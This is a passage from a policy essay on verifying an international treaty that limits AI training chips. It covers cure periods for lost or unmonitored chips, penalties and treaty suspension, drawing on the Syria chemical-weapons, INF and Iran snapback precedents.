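The loosest definition of a cure requires only that the host let inspectors in. This is the right cure when the host had refused them entry, but a host whose containers held only 140 chips could also meet it by opening the doors. A stricter definition requires inspectors to find every chip. A host that lost chips in a fire could never meet it, while one that had removed chips and returned them would meet it at once.

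A better definition is a new trusted record, with an explanation for any loss. The treaty should break this into a short, closed list, so that the host knows when it has finished. For the two containers, the list might be:

1. Inspectors have checked every chip against the register, and the host has shown what happened to any that are gone.
2. New seals and working cameras cover the store, and the cameras have backup power.
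3. The host has handed over the records it had to keep and answered the inspectors' written questions.

The list does not require the host to show what the chips did during the nine unmonitored days, since an innocent host may not be able to show this. Inspectors would close the case with those days marked as unexplained, and could re-examine them if monitoring lapsed again at the same store.

The head of the inspectorate should certify the cure. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, each council member can veto the Technical Body's decisions, so a host on the council could veto a report that it had failed to cure the break, and its rival could veto a certificate that it had succeeded. A certificate would be safer if overturning it required both governments to agree. The inspectorate also needs a deadline, perhaps five days, or the host's time could run out while inspectors write their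 report.

Some delays are not the host's fault. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects under the Chemical Weapons Convention, withdrew its staff from Syria on 17 March 2026 because of threats in the region. It sent a new team in early May, according to OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). Counting those weeks against Syria would have been unfair. But missing chips keep working while inspectors wait for safer conditions. A treaty could therefore pause the countdown to penalties during such delays but should keep precautions, such as a power-off order, in force.

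The IAEA's Statute gives a state a "reasonable time" to put things right but doesn't define it, and the agency's Board put off reporting Iran for 15 months. In other disputes, governments have set fixed periods.

### Ninety days for Syria

In April 2020 OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The attacks implied that Syria still had weapons it should have declared when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. On 9 July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the attacks, declare all its remaining chemical weapons, and resolve every open question about its original declaration. The vote was 29 to three with nine abstentions, AFP reported.

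The Director-General wrote to Syria's deputy foreign minister on 20 July, offering help, and got no reply. His two-page report of 14 October, OPCW's *Implementation of EC-94/DEC.2 on Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2020), went through the three demands one by one and recorded that Syria had met none of them. This is a good model for a chip inspectorate because it settled whether Syria had complied and left only the response to debate.

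The Council had already decided that if Syria failed to put things right, it would recommend action to the conference of all member states. The conference still did not act until 21 April 2021, 196 days after the deadline. The decision needed a two-thirds majority and passed by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions, according to DW. Under OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), Syria lost its votes in the conference and the Council and its right to stand for the Council or hold office. It kept all its duties, including the duty to accept inspections. The convention allows stronger steps, up to referral to the United Nations, as Arms Control Association's *OPCW Rebukes Syria's Chemical Weapons Program* (2020) explains.

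Reuters (2026) called the loss of rights largely symbolic, and Bashar al-Assad's government never complied. Rebels overthrew it in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors in. By May 2026 they had visited more than 20 sites, but 19 of 26 questions about the declaration remained open and Syria had not completed any of the three measures. Assad's officials could have answered faster than the new government, since they had run the programme. Even so, probably no government could have met the demand to resolve every open question in 90 days.

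The strict test later made it harder to reward cooperation. Under the 2021 decision, Syria would regain its rights only after the Director-General reported that all three measures were complete. In November 2025 the conference let the Council restore them after considering "any progress made", and added that this set no precedent (OPCW, *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic*, 2025). The Council did so by consensus on 9 July 2026 (Taha, *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*, 2026), exactly six years after it had set the 90-day deadline.

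Abdulghany, in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, notes that Syria had not met the original test, although it had opened its sites and records and amended its declaration in June. In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions destroyed under their supervision since 2014, according to the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). A chip treaty could avoid needing a special exception by restoring each right when the host completes a particular step.

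The new Syrian government also had a custody break when seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo that the OPCW already knew about. The army opened an investigation, and the government sent the OPCW the preliminary findings. The investigation was still open in May, two months before the Council restored Syria's rights. A host that investigates a loss and shares what it finds should get more time than one that does not answer letters.

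### Sixty days for Russia

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking it with a new cruise missile, the 9M729. On 4 December 2018 US Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach and said the United States would suspend its own obligations in 60 days unless Russia returned to full and verifiable compliance.

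Russia denied the breach. In January 2019 it showed foreign military officials the missile's launch container and said the missile could fly only 480 km. American officials stayed away because nobody can judge a missile's range by looking at its container. They wanted Russia to destroy the missiles verifiably. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so no neutral inspector could test either side's account.

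When the 60 days ran out on 2 February, the United States suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Russia suspended its obligations the same day, and the treaty ended on 2 August. President Trump had announced in October 2018, before the deadline was set, that he would leave the treaty, so Russia may have doubted that compliance would save the treaty.

Neither deadline produced a cure. The test for Syria was clear but the penalty was weak, while Russia faced a heavy consequence and had no agreed way to show that it had complied. These were also hard cases, because both governments denied having the weapons they were supposed to give up. The 60-day US deadlines for export checks apparently worked better with China, whose companies wanted American goods.

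### How long can chips stay missing?

The draft's definitions give a limit for the cure period. Scher and colleagues rate an H100 at 989 trillion operations a second. At that speed, one chip would take about 11,700 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, the threshold for a banned training run. Doubling the number of chips would halve the time. The draft sets a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for post-training (further training of an existing model).

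| Chips missing | Time to 10²⁴ operations at full speed | Time to 10²⁴ at 40 per cent of full speed | Time to 10²³ at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 5 years | 73 days |
| 60 | 195 days | 16 months | 20 days |
| 200 | 58 days | 146 days | 6 days |
| 2,000 | 6 days | 15 days | 14 hours |

The 40 per cent column uses the same assumption as the earlier estimates for the storage example. In the full-speed columns, every chip runs at its maximum speed from the first hour, with power, cooling and fast connections already in place. No thief would manage that, so a real run would normally take longer.

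The draft counts operations in whichever number format gives the higher total. This shortens the time, because an H100 can do about twice as many operations in the less precise 8-bit format. At 40 per cent of their 8-bit speed, 200 chips would need about 73 days, so a limit of 58 days is cautious but not extreme.

The post-training limit is harder to protect. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, and many of these are free to download. A thief could start from one of them. Running at full speed, 200 chips would pass the post-training limit in six days, before the nine dark days were over, and no useful cure period could prevent this.

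The limit also has to cover the time before the loss is discovered and the time governments need to act after the deadline. If 200 chips are missing, nine of the 58 days have passed before anyone knows, and governments might need another 14 to act, which leaves about 35 days for the cure. If all 2,000 chips are missing, the time has run out before inspectors discover the loss.

A treaty could set the limit in chip-days, the number of missing chips multiplied by the days they have been missing. A host that lost more chips would have less time, and repeated small losses would all count toward the same limit. The limit would also shrink whenever the Director-General lowered the training thresholds. If the thresholds had to fall to a third of their level within a year to keep pace with better algorithms, the limit for 200 chips would drop from 58 days to about 19.

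None of this limits the cure period for chips that inspectors have found and sealed. Those chips perform no operations during a standstill, so the host could have six months to rebuild its records without added danger. But if the host keeps inspectors out, nobody can confirm the standstill, and the treaty should count every chip inside as missing.

### A response window that shrinks

The calculation for missing chips concerns one stolen batch, whereas Gan asks in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) how much time a government has when its rival secretly restarts a whole national programme.

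In Gan's model, a leading country and a follower six months behind agree to stop training stronger models, but both keep adding chips, doubling their computing capacity every six months. If the follower secretly restarts on the first day, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. Catching up takes longer than the original six-month gap because the follower learns mostly by copying the leader, and has less to copy as it gets closer. If it restarts after a year, it has four times as much computing capacity and needs 8.61 months. If it restarts after two years, it needs 5.74 months.

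A country that cheats risks inspectors discovering its programme in time. Gan assigns a value to what each country gets from cooperating, racing and getting ahead unopposed. With those values, a 32 per cent chance of timely discovery is enough to deter cheating. As the window shrinks, maintaining that chance takes more monitoring, and below 6.89 months the monitoring would cost more than either country gains from the agreement. The window shrinks to that length after 18.9 months.

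A cure period uses up part of this window, because the other country waits before responding. In Gan's example, a one-month delay in responding brings the end of workable cooperation forward to month 14.8, and a two-month delay brings it forward to month 10.9. By interpolation between Gan's figures, a 90-day cure period like Syria's would bring it forward to about month 7.

Other assumptions also change the date substantially. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps cooperation workable until month 31.8. If the follower had as much computing capacity as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and the agreement could not start at the original monitoring cost. This is worrying for the United States and China to the extent that they are close rivals.

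Gan presents the numbers as an illustrative scenario and says the values given to survival and strategic control are not based on evidence. The model also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, although in the same scenario the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final capability milestone first. It has no false alarms and no honest hosts that need time to explain themselves, so it includes the drawback of a cure period but leaves out its main benefit.

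The general point is more reliable than the dates. If the parties keep adding chips during a pause, a cure period that was safe when they signed may later be too long. The parties could shorten the period on a schedule or limit how many chips they add.

Gan's model also raises doubts about drastic penalties. The leader's only possible response in the model is to end the pause and race. When Gan sets the chance that a race ends in catastrophe at 80 per cent, the figure from the wider scenario, the leader at first prefers to keep waiting, and the threat to race does not become credible for 6.1 months. A government may be more willing to impose a smaller penalty, and a rival may be more likely to believe that it will.

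### Should consequences need a vote?

Syria's penalty needed a vote, which came more than six months late. The UN Security Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran instead required a vote to prevent the penalty. If a government in the deal notified the Council of "significant non-performance" by Iran, UN sanctions would return unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so the veto, which normally protects a state from sanctions, could be used to bring them back.

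Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025 and offered to support a delay of up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. Iran signed the Cairo agreement with the IAEA 12 days later, but the three governments did not think it was enough. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four of the 15 votes. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension also won four, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time.

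The procedure ran on schedule, but governments disagreed over whether anyone had validly started it. Iran, Russia and China argued that the Europeans had skipped steps in the deal's dispute procedure and had broken their promises to Iran. The Europeans replied that they had started the dispute procedure in 2020 and that Iran had exceeded the deal's nuclear limits for years. The resolution appointed no one to settle the dispute. The European Union reimposed its own sanctions within two days, while Russia and China refused to accept that the UN sanctions were back in force.

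The Council had seen a similar dispute in 2020, when the United States tried to start the same procedure after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the other 14 members rejected the attempt.

The return of sanctions did not get inspectors into the bombed sites either. Iran had warned that it would abandon the Cairo agreement if sanctions returned. An automatic penalty gives the host a reason to act before the deadline, but once it takes effect, the host may see less reason to cooperate unless cooperating can get the penalty lifted.

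For chips, the consequence should take effect when the inspectorate records a specified fact, such as the lack of a certificate on the last day of the cure period. As with automatic inspections, no rival would have to make an accusation, so a rival's own record would be irrelevant. The council could still stop the consequence by consensus, but the host could not stop it alone.

Votes are still useful for serious penalties. A vote lets governments consider unforeseen evidence that a formula would leave out, and a large majority makes it harder for the host to dismiss the result as a rival's plot.

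### Graded measures for chips

The earliest measures should be automatic and easy to reverse, with votes for those that accuse the host or do lasting damage.

| Trigger | Measure | Who decides | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring fails | Affected chips stay off and unmoved | Automatic | Inspectors check and release each group |
| The count finds a shortage, or the host refuses a count | Missing chips count against the host's quota | Automatic | The host produces the chips or proves their destruction |
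| The cure period ends without a certificate | The host hands working chips to the inspectorate and receives no new ones | Automatic unless the council agrees to an extension | The inspectorate certifies the cure |
| The host still does not cooperate | Suspension of some treaty rights | Council vote | Rights return as the host completes listed steps |
| Diversion or a lasting refusal | Partial or full suspension of the treaty | Other parties, under agreed rules | The host returns to compliance |

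The quota would be new, since the draft by Scher and colleagues restricts where chips are and what they do but sets no national total. Suppose a treaty allows a host to run 100,000 H100-equivalents. If 60 are missing, it may run only 99,940 of those it still has. The missing chips count against the quota, whoever took them, because they are presumed to be running somewhere.

A one-for-one deduction would be too mild, because it would let a dishonest host swap 60 monitored chips for 60 secret ones. Under the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, a country that exceeded its emissions limit had to make up 1.3 tonnes in the next period for every excess tonne. At that rate, the deduction for 60 missing chips would be 78. Canada, which was far over its limit, announced its withdrawal from the protocol in 2011, before the penalty could apply. A deduction for missing chips should start as soon as the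 count finds a shortage, so that the host cannot avoid it by withdrawing first.

Surrender is a heavier measure, so the inspectorate should store surrendered chips before anyone destroys them. It can then return them if the missing 60 are found, for example under a collapsed roof. The penalty also has to be large enough to matter. The 200 chips are worth about $6 million, a small sum for a government that wants a secret AI programme. Stopping new deliveries would hurt more, because the host would fall further behind with each generation of chips.

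Taking away voting rights would not work for the two main powers. If the United States lost its vote on a two-member council, China would control the agreement, and neither government would sign a treaty that allowed this. A more realistic measure is to withhold the written approval that the draft requires for training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. The host should keep its right to see inspection results from other countries. Without them, it would have good reason to suspect the other countries and leave.

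### When a breach can suspend the treaty

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets general rules for agreements between states, allows parties to suspend or end a treaty after a "material breach". Article 60 defines this as rejecting the treaty without legal grounds or violating a provision essential to its purpose. China has joined the convention, and the United States accepts many of its rules as customary law although it has not joined.

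If one party to a two-state treaty commits a material breach, the other can suspend or end the treaty. In a larger treaty, the other parties can do so by unanimous agreement. A state specially affected by the breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. If the breach radically changes the position of every party, any of the others can suspend its own obligations. Lawyers usually give disarmament treaties as the example of this last case, and a chip treaty would probably qualify too.

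Proven diversion should count as a material breach, and so should refusing every form of managed access until the cure period has expired, because the agreement depends on inspection. A camera failure should not count, or every power cut would give a party grounds to leave the treaty. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows a treaty to set its own rules on breach, so the drafters can write these definitions into the text.

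The treaty should also set its own notice period. The Vienna Convention normally requires three months' notice before a state suspends a treaty, except in cases of special urgency. Three months is longer than the 58-day limit for 200 missing chips.

Acting too early is also legally risky. In May 1992 Hungary gave Czechoslovakia six days' notice that it was ending a treaty on dams along the Danube. Czechoslovakia was building works to divert the river but had not yet diverted it. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1997 that Hungary's notice was premature because Czechoslovakia had not yet broken the treaty. A government that suspended a chip treaty on day 20 of a 35-day cure period, because it expected the host to fail, could lose a case for the same reason.

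Full suspension may also give a cheating host what it wants. When the INF Treaty ended, both countries were free to build the missiles it had banned. If a chip treaty ended too, a host that had secretly trained a model with 200 chips could openly train the next one with 200,000. Article 60 allows a state to suspend a treaty in part, so other parties could stop selling chips to the host and end joint projects with it while keeping the training limits and inspections in force for everyone.

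### When an accident starts the process

Automatic measures will sometimes penalise honest hosts. If honest hosts missed the cure deadline in only 5 per cent of the roughly 280 breaks a year estimated earlier, slow paperwork or a late spare part would lead to surrender and a stop on deliveries 14 times a year.

The danger is greater between rivals that already assume bad intent. Suppose a software fault disables the cameras at a large Chinese data centre and the standstill shuts the centre down. Beijing might suspect American sabotage and respond by restricting inspectors elsewhere, which would trigger further automatic measures. Sabotage would also become more attractive, because a government could shut down a rival's chips by cutting the camera feed.

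The narrow standstill proposed earlier, with chips released in groups, would reduce both problems. The treaty should also state that an automatic measure is a precaution and does not show that the host violated anything. This matters under the draft by Scher and colleagues, where breaches of the custody rules can help justify a military strike.

The head of the inspectorate could also have the power to delay an automatic penalty once, for 72 hours, if the evidence points to an accident. This would give the two governments time to talk before the host lost any hardware. But 2,000 missing chips running at full speed could complete half of a banned training run in that time, so the delay should never apply to the power-off or to the search for missing chips.
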